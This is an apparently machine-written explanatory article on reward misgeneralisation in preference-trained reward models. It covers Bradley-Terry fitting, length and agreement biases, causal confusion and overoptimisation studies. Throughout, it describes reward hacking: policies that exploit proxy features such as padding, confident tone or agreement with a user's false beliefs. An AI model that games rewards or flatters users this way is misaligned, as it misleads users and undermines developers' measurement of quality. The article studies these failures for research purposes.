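# Reward misgeneralisation: how reward models come to reward length, confidence and agreement instead of quality

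## How preference-trained reward models work

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with an altered output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system read two responses and picked the better one. They then use its scores to train a second language model, or to choose among that model's answers. Reward misgeneralisation occurs when the reward model learns a rule that matches the comparisons in its training data but scores other responses wrongly. This can happen even when every judgement in the data is correct. Typical examples are rules that favour long answers, confident answers, or answers that agree with the user.

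Suppose a user has read that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, and asks whether this is true. One answer is a single sentence: no, the wall is far too narrow to make out from that distance. The other confirms the claim without hedging and adds the wall's length and some history, over four paragraphs. A judge who knows the facts will pick the short answer, but one who is in a hurry or half remembers hearing the claim may well pick the long one.

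A reward model learns very little from one choice, but developers collect tens of thousands of them, and what the model learns depends on what the winning answers have in common. If many judges are hurried, long wrong answers will often win, and a reward model that scores such answers highly has fitted its data correctly. This error is called reward misspecification, and it comes from the judgements. Suppose instead that every judge was careful, but that on most other prompts the correct answer was also the longer one. The rules "correct answers win" and "longer answers win" would then pick out nearly the same winners, and a reward model that had learned the second rule would look accurate until somebody tested it on a question like the one about the wall, where the longer answer is wrong.

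### Collecting the comparisons

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their version became the standard. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. This produced a policy, meaning a language model whose answers are being trained or selected, that could follow instructions fairly well. The team then sampled four to nine answers to each prompt, mostly from this policy, and asked a labeler to rank them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The training set held 33,000 prompts.

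Reward models are trained on comparisons, rather than marks out of ten or more example answers, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He also cautions that the chosen answer need only be better than its rival, and both may be wrong. A label therefore records which answer was preferred, but not whether either would satisfy an expert.

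Labelers also disagree with one another. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed about 73 per cent of the time. In a separate test, the team split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent. The small drop is decent evidence that the reward models had learned more than the tastes of particular people. But it provides no evidence about which properties of the answers produced the scores, because a rule such as "longer is better" would carry over just as well if both groups' choices happened to fit it.

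A reward model also depends on the standard its labelers apply. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since this was what the team really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from judgements based on a somewhat different standard from its designers' own.

### Fitting the scores

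To build the reward model, developers take the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number for the whole text. They then need a rule that connects two scores with a judge's choice. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response A to response B on prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores:

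P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero between two scores gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a value close to 1. Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the short answer about the wall and 2.0 to the long one. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a judge will pick the long answer 69 times in 100.

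The loss for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the judge picks the long answer, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the judge picks the short one. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The push on the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave the other outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Over many judgements of the same pair, the pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the share of judges who chose that answer. If seven in ten judges prefer the short answer, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in its favour.

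In practice no pair gets that many judges. The reward model uses the same parameters to score every pair, so its scores for the two answers about the wall depend mostly on what it has learned from other prompts. Learning across prompts makes the model useful on new text, but it can also lead the model to learn a wrong rule.

Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding 10 to the scores of both answers about the wall gives 11.2 and 12.0, and the predicted preference is still 0.69. The added amount can even vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions that differ only in this way imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the training objective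 described below. Scores of 2.0 on one prompt and 1.2 on another therefore do not show that the first answer is better. A length bonus, however, usually changes the predicted preference, because two answers to the same prompt usually differ in length. At 0.01 a word, a 300-word answer would score 2.8 higher than a 20-word answer if the two were otherwise equal, giving a predicted preference of 94 per cent.

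### Using the scores

Developers can use a reward model's scores to retrain the policy, or to choose among its answers without retraining it.

Retraining works in rounds. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the answers with better-than-average scores more probable. Developers also charge the policy for moving away from the base policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The objective is to maximise

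average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the base policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β is the KL penalty, and 1/β is the strength of the optimisation. (Notation varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the strength itself, so that a larger β in their formulas means more pressure.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

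This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the base probability of every answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base policy gives only the two answers about the wall, the short one 80 per cent of the time and the long one 20 per cent, with scores of 1.2 and 2.0 as before. With β = 1, the best policy gives the long answer 36 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 93 per cent of the time. The reward model's mistake is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty gives it more effect on the policy. Actual training only approximates this solution, though Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO are designed to reach it and come close when the policy is flexible enough and training runs near convergence.

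Best-of-N selection is simpler than training. The developer draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. With the same two answers, best-of-4 returns the long one if it appears at least once in four draws, which happens 59 per cent of the time. With 16 draws, this rises to 97 per cent. Increasing N therefore strengthens the optimisation, much as increasing 1/β does in training. With strong enough optimisation, either method can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward at the expense of quality.

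Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works in reverse. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in any comparison between two answers. The remaining term, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), is an implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. If training has doubled an answer's probability and β is 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, about 0.07. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression in place of r in the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss then contains only the policy and the base policy, so developers can train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. DPO still fits the same comparisons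 under the same assumption about how judges choose. If "longer is better" fits those comparisons, the policy can learn that rule directly, just as a reward model can.

### Where developers still use learned rewards

In early 2023, RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training, the work done on a language model after its initial training on text. By 2026 it is one component among several. Lambert places it in the stage that shapes style and other preferences that are hard to put into words, while a growing share of computing power goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, so the developer doesn't need a learned preference model to judge it.

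*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that automatic checking settles whether an answer is correct but not what to reward, and that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. Most of what people ask a chatbot also has no answer that a program can check. One alternative is an AI judge, a language model that the developer prompts to say which of two answers is better. Many developers now use these judgements instead of human ones to create preference data. Lambert reports that AI judges still tend to score lower than existing reward models on tests of reward modelling, and that the balance of human and AI judgements used for the latest models is not public.

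Written rubrics split quality into separate criteria, which an AI judge marks one at a time. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on essay scoring, defines the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response satisfies. If three criteria carry weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and the last earns 4/6. Unlike a reward model's parameters, the criteria are readable by anyone, and a developer worried about padding can write a criterion against it. One rubric that Lambert reproduces has an item for leaving out unnecessary detail.

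Rubric-based rewards can still depend on learned judgement, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the model that applies the rubric to match the median score from several frontier models. This reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but an error that the models share would be passed on. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics, and rewards it partly for rubrics that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. If those people tended to prefer longer reports, this would reward criteria that longer reports are more likely to meet.

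### True quality and proxy features

True quality is what the designers want a response to have, and a reward model can only estimate it. A proxy feature is a measurable property of a response that correlates with quality in the training data but does not itself make the response good. A proxy feature can therefore change while quality stays the same. Printing every paragraph of a correct answer twice doubles its length but tells the reader nothing new. Removing "probably" from a false claim makes it sound more confident, but the claim is still false. Reversing the user's stated opinion can turn an answer from agreement to disagreement without changing a word of the answer.

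Length is still related to quality. A hard question takes more words to answer properly, and an answer that stops early may omit a step the user needed. Under a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, an AI judge must consider depth and level of detail but not let length influence the verdict. It is not obvious how a judge can do both. Lambert also argues that an answer's style of presentation is crucial to how people learn from it, so a preference for the fuller or better-organised answer is sometimes correct.

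On questions with settled answers, such as the boiling point of water, the more confident response is often the better one, because people who know the answer tend to state it plainly and people who are unsure tend to hedge. But a writer who is wrong can sound just as confident.

Good answers often agree with the user because many of users' beliefs are true. Shapira and colleagues define agreement as the degree to which a response endorses the stance in the prompt, whether or not that stance is true, and they count it as sycophancy only when the stance is false. If a reward model were trained only on comparisons from prompts where the user is right, it would have no way to learn the difference between accuracy and agreement.

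## How a reward model learns a stand-in for quality

A proxy feature can gain weight even if it goes along with quality in only some of the training pairs. Take 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, each with one correct answer and one incorrect answer of a different length. In 80 of the pairs, the correct answer is the longer one. The raters know the facts and pick the correct answer every time. A developer then trains a reward model whose only input is which answer is longer. It scores the longer answer w and the shorter one 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model the longer answer wins with probability σ(w). The fit is best when this probability equals the share of pairs that the longer answer won:

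σ(w) = 0.8, so w = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

This reward model ranks about 80 per cent of the training pairs correctly, and about 80 per cent of new pairs from the same source. It rewards length, though no rater did. Suppose the developer now uses it on questions about popular misconceptions, where the myth takes longer to tell than the truth, and the correct answer is longer in only 20 per cent of pairs. Its accuracy falls to 20 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

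Real reward models read the whole text, but they still have to work out from it whether an answer is correct. When a question is too hard for the model, length may be one of the few useful clues left. If the model can judge correctness, training on perfect labels will eventually favour correctness over length, since correctness predicts the winner in all 100 pairs and length in only 80. Length still gains weight early on. If both weights start at zero, the first training step raises the length weight 0.6 times as much as the correctness weight, because the longer answer wins in 80 pairs and loses in 20, a net of 60 compared with 100 for correctness.

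### Mistakes and preferences in the labels

Suppose instead that the raters are fallible. They choose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time when it is the longer one, but only 70 per cent of the time when it is the shorter one. This time the reward model has both features as inputs, with a weight c for being correct and a weight l for being longer. The correct answer leads by c + l when it is also longer and by c − l when it is shorter. The best fit is therefore

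c + l = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

c − l = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

which gives c ≈ 1.52 and l ≈ 0.68.

The share of pairs in which the correct answer is longer does not appear in these equations, so the length weight stays at 0.68 even if the developer rebalances the data to make the correct answer longer in exactly half the pairs. In the earlier example, where the labels are perfect, the same rebalancing would reduce the length weight to zero, because the longer answer would win only half the time. The error is therefore misgeneralisation when the labels are perfect, but misspecification when the raters are fallible, because their labels contain a preference for length.

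Rater errors have this effect only if they correlate with the feature. If raters pick the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time whatever its length, both equations give 2.20 and the length weight is zero. Errors correlate with length if hurried raters take length as a sign of effort, and with agreement if raters who share a user's belief prefer the answer that agrees with it.

In this example the reward model still ranks every correct answer first, since even a short correct answer scores 0.85 higher than a longer wrong one. But some answers are far longer than others, and if the bonus grows in proportion to the difference in length, a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one once that difference exceeds about 2.3 times the usual gap.

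A few labelling mistakes can be enough to ruin a text generator if they coincide with a particular feature. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They wrote each grid as a sequence of numbers and trained a small language model to complete a grid from its first part. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. The classifier was trained on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. The team deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids, 0.05 per cent of the data, as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did.

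On test grids from the same source, the classifier was 99.3 per cent accurate, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the team tested. After reinforcement learning, about 85 per cent of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15 per cent were valid. A generator that had imitated the "valid" grids, mistakes included, produced valid ones 74.7 per cent of the time. The mislabelled grids were only a few of the half a million examples it imitated, whereas the generator trained on the reward could easily score highly by producing more grids like them.

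### Correct labels and misleading features

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the cause of a label instead of the cause itself. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe their paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, as the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned rewards. They used simulated robots, for which they could write down the true reward and so knew which features mattered. In Reacher, one of the three main tasks, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

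For each task, the team took a policy that already performed well and mixed in random actions at six rates, from none to all. This gave 324 attempts that varied widely in quality, and 52,326 possible pairs. The team used the true reward to pick the winner of each pair, so the labels contained no mistakes. A small neural network then learned a reward from the pairs, and the team trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

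| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one. On Reacher, the worse policy scored 45.0 and the better one 3.4. Poor training of the policies can't explain the failures, because the worse policies had learned behaviour that the reward models rated very highly.

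In most of the feeding robot's recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward depended on the signed difference in position, which also reflects whether the spoon is in front of the mouth or behind it. The two change together while the spoon is in front of the face, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, so the policy moved it towards the back of the person's head. On Reacher, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

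Reacher's true reward does not depend on joint speed or joint angles. When Tien and colleagues removed such distractor features from the reward model's input, performance on Reacher improved greatly, and the more of them they left in, the worse it became. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because the error there came from a feature that the true reward does use, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

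Using a larger network did not reliably fix the problem. The team measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than the smaller network's on the attempts in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

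The team also simulated imperfect judges, including one that flipped one label in ten and one that skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, where mistakes unrelated to length left the weight on length at zero. One likely reason is that the arithmetic doesn't account for chance. In a finite set of labels, some mistakes will happen to correlate with some feature, and a network with many inputs can fit them.

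These networks were small, took at most a few dozen numbers as input, and learned from labels computed by a formula. Bakshi and Bose later found the same pattern with human labels in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026). They studied a robot planner that tries out many sequences of actions in simulation and favours those that a learned reward scores highly. For a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, they compared pairs of video clips themselves without knowing the true scores, and agreed with the true ranking on nearly 98 per cent of the pairs they could decide. With a reward learned from 300 of these labels, the planner failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs at the harder search settings, although the policy it started from had opened it 10 times out of 10.

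Pang and colleagues found natural correlations of this kind in text as well. They trained a scorer on translations from Chinese in which experts had marked the errors, and used it to reward a translation model word by word. The experts had reasonably marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses ("...") as free of error. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the model's translations contained an ellipsis. In another run the model overused "conduct", a word that made up 0.01 per cent of the annotated text and that the experts had marked correct about 95 per cent of the time. The model began to write that countries could "conduct the evidence". Rewards rose during training, but BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, never got above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained by imitation.

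The study's generators were small, specialised models, not general chatbots, and in the Sudoku runs the team set the KL penalty to whatever gave the highest reward. The team claims only that such failures occur and doesn't say how easily. The ellipsis case is still good evidence for the natural route, because the experts had done their work properly on real translations and nobody had planted an error.

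### Causes missing from the input

A reward model will also rely on a proxy if its input leaves out what raters responded to. Tien and colleagues tested this separately on the feeding task. When the reward model had information about the food, the resulting policy succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4.0 per cent, with the robot bringing the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without any information about the food. The robot could therefore do the task without this information, but the reward model could not learn the task from the comparisons. It put extra weight on distance to the mouth and on joint movements that had nothing to do with the true reward.

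Sometimes a reward model has the information it needs but cannot easily use it. To scratch an itch, a robot must touch the right place with its tool, move the tool along the skin and not press too hard. The reward model received all the necessary measurements, but the robot still failed to scratch, even when the team tried more data, larger networks and the removal of distractors. Performance rose sharply once they added one input recording whether a scratch had taken place. Similarly, everything needed to check whether a proof is correct may be on the page, but a reward model that cannot follow the proof will have to rely on something simpler.

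With chatbots, the missing cause may lie in the person who gives the judgement. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers often gather comparisons from users who type their own question, receive two answers and pick one, so the user's aims can affect both the question and the choice. Suppose experts tend to ask technical questions and like short answers, while beginners ask simple questions and like long ones. A reward model with no record of who is asking may learn that technical questions call for short answers, and then misjudge what a beginner with a technical question needs. The paper's case study uses data with a similar structure, in which raters judged one set of prompts only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness.

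### Responses outside the data

Training comparisons do little to constrain a reward model's scores for responses unlike those they contain. In a third Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier only on valid and invalid grids that ended in 1. It was 96.5 per cent accurate on test grids of the same kind. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. The generator trained with this classifier as its reward earned an average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10 per cent of its grids were valid.

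The same thing happened when a summariser was rewarded according to a classifier's judgement of whether its summaries were faithful to a group of news articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but the summariser learned to produce much shorter ones, more than 90 per cent of them two tokens or fewer. Summaries this short contain almost nothing that could contradict the articles. The gap in the training data favoured brevity in this case, so length bias need not always favour long answers.

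### Leanings inherited from the pretrained model

Since a reward model usually starts out as a language model, leanings from pretraining, the initial training on text, can persist in its scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions that called for a one-word answer, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary. They then compared words of agency, such as "success" and "skills", with words of communion, such as "love" and "friends". Over 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing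 ever. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning that the group averages lay about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

The developers of these models could have used different preference data, so the team trained two reward models of its own, one on a small Llama and one on a small Gemma, with the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings. The difference was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through. Before any reward training, the language models also differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave to these words. This is strong evidence that the difference came from the starting models and not from the comparisons. A plausible explanation is that training changes a score only when the comparisons require it. If few comparisons depend on whether an answer mentions freedom or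 love, the scores for those words will stay close to where pretraining left them.

More comparisons narrowed the gap, but it took about 100,000 or more to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma in the team's experiments. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, although their training method was designed to preserve the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues tested values in one-word answers and did not measure length, confidence or agreement, so their results don't show whether pretraining also gives those three features an initial advantage.

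### Why more data of the same kind may not help

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which no amount of data is enough to separate the effect of size from that of colour. A robot has to pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every training comparison, one box is large and red, the other is small and blue, and the person prefers the large one. If the reward is *a* points for being large plus *b* points for being red, the large red box leads by *a* + *b* in every pair, so the training loss depends only on that sum. If the best sum is 3, the weights (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) fit equally well. But when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, the large box leads by 3 under the first pair of weights, ties under the second, and loses by 3 under the third.

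In this sense, preference data do not identify the intended reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one. When several rules fit the labels equally well, which one the model learns depends on other things, such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights. For example, a penalty on the sum of squared weights would lead to (1.5, 1.5) here.

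In the 80-in-100 example, the longer answer is not the correct one in 20 pairs, so a reward model that can recognise correctness could use those pairs to separate it from length. More data would help such a model. But a reward model that has only length as input would just become more precise in its estimate of the length weight, 1.39, which the designers did not want. The standard error would fall from about 0.25 with 100 pairs to about 0.025 with 10,000. Likewise, ten thousand more judgements from raters who favour long answers would only make the estimate of 0.68 more precise.

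A theorem from Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, separates the two parts of the problem. For a reward model whose score cannot change faster than a fixed rate K,

error on new data ≤ error on data like the training set + (K / 2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of data, the smallest average distance that examples of one kind would have to move to match the other. More comparisons from the original source can lower the first term but do not change W. The result is an upper limit, so the true error may be much smaller, but it does not guarantee that a low test error will carry over to answers far from the training data.

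The experiments support this unevenly. When Tien and colleagues increased the training data from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons, success on the feeding task rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 per cent, but success on itch scratching rose only from 0 to 1.3 per cent. When the simulated judges made mistakes, adding data seemed to make the policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same. The one clear exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the reward learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

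Bakshi and Bose found a similar split. With 500 computer-generated labels, harder search lowered the true return on both the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. With 2,000 labels, harder search raised the drawer result from 899 to 948 but still lowered the plate result from 977 to 319. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they also prove how many labels are enough to guarantee that search will help. This number grows in proportion to how much more widely the planner's options vary than the labelled examples did. The number of comparisons therefore matters less than whether they cover what the reward model will later score.

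Comparisons that separate quality from its stand-in can help a reward model more than a larger number of ordinary comparisons. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples until the agent stops, so in attempts that end at the goal, calm water predicts success. But an agent rewarded for calm water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere. Their method selects the comparisons expected to most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and builds a full ranking from the answers. In a version with lava to avoid, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of questions, mainly because the reward model learned the wrong feature in fewer of the five runs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti acknowledge that the evidence is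 weak with so few runs.

Hwang and colleagues instead ask people why they preferred one attempt, for instance because it picked up the large box. Their method converts the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation, and trains the model to base the preference mostly on features along that direction. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions change after training. But the approach needs raters to know their own reasons. A rater who chose the longer answer without noticing its length would give some other reason, and the method would train the model on that.

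## How optimisation separates reward from quality

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still make a policy worse once the policy trains on its scores. Training shifts the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which the reward model is more likely than others to have overrated. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to aim for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how higher reward usually goes with better answers early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

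### Why high scores contain more error

Under a KL penalty of β, as explained earlier, the best policy reweights each answer's base probability by exp(r/β). To see what this does to mistakes, write the score r as true quality V plus an error X. The multiplier then splits in two:

exp(r/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

Optimisation raises the probability of both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Overestimating an answer's quality by one point has the same effect as a one-point increase in its actual quality.

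Suppose the base policy gives two equally good answers equally often. The reward model overrates one by 1 point and underrates the other by 1 point, so its average error is zero. With β = 1, the best policy gives the overrated answer 88 per cent of the time, and the average error rises to 0.76. With β = 0.2, it gives the overrated answer almost every time, and the average error is close to 1. Best-of-N selection works in a similar way. An answer can be selected because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger sample is more likely to include a badly overrated answer.

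The policy in this example has gained reward without getting better or worse, because the two answers are equally good. Quality falls only if whatever raises the score also does some harm.

The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore lead to different policies under the same penalty. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

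### An example with content and padding

Suppose that each answer has an amount of content q and an amount of padding l. Under the base policy the two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A negative l means that the answer is terser than usual. The reward model adds the two together, but in truth padding never helps, and very terse and very padded answers are both worse:

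proxy reward = q + l

true quality = q − 0.25l²

Let t = 1/β be the optimisation strength. The best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(t(q + l)), up to rescaling. Multiplying a standard normal distribution by exp(tq) gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of t, so the average content and the average padding both move from 0 to t. The average proxy reward therefore rises by 2t. The average of l² rises from 1 to 1 + t², so true quality changes by t − 0.25t². Each shift adds t²/2 to the KL divergence, for a total of t².

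| Strength t | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Quality is highest at t = 2. Between t = 2 and t = 4, the proxy reward doubles while quality falls back to the base policy's level. At t = 5, quality is 1.25 points below that level. A developer who tracked only the reward would see it rise steadily throughout.

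The reward model's scores correlate fairly well with true quality on the base policy's answers (0.67). Most of those answers have little padding, and an answer with l = 1 loses only 0.25 points. At t = 4, the typical answer has l = 4 and loses 4 points, which cancels the entire gain from better content.

### Measuring the gap with a gold reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. They called it overoptimisation, which means optimising against a reward model so far that true performance suffers. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as true quality. They called this model the gold reward model.

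The team used the gold model to score pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 labelled comparisons, of which they kept 10 per cent for testing. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

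As the optimisation grew stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

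The constants a and b take different values for the two methods. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A larger a makes quality improve faster at the start, and a larger b makes it decline earlier and more steeply. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the other curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). In the example with content and padding, d equals t and quality changes by d(1 − 0.25d), which is the best-of-N formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

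Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula still predicted the gold scores well. It is therefore unlikely that the formula fit the earlier results only because it was flexible. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite at that point.

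One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring was a confused description of a tornado, with 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, slightly above the correct answer's gold score. Results for single prompts are noisy, but this one illustrates that the gold model is itself a learned reward model with errors of its own. The experiment treats gold scores as true quality, so its curves leave out any harm from raters preferring the wrong answer, as they acknowledge.

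Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and the trend was smooth enough for the team to predict the peak from the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient *a* worked for proxies of every size, and only *b* fell as the proxy grew. A bigger reward model therefore did little to speed up the early improvement, but it slowed the later decline.

The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. Averaged over proxy sizes, the test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, close to the 0.693 expected from chance. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

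Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not overoptimise sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from the reward model.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. Surprisingly, adding one did not improve the policy's gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The policy stopped moving away sooner, much as if training had ended early. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

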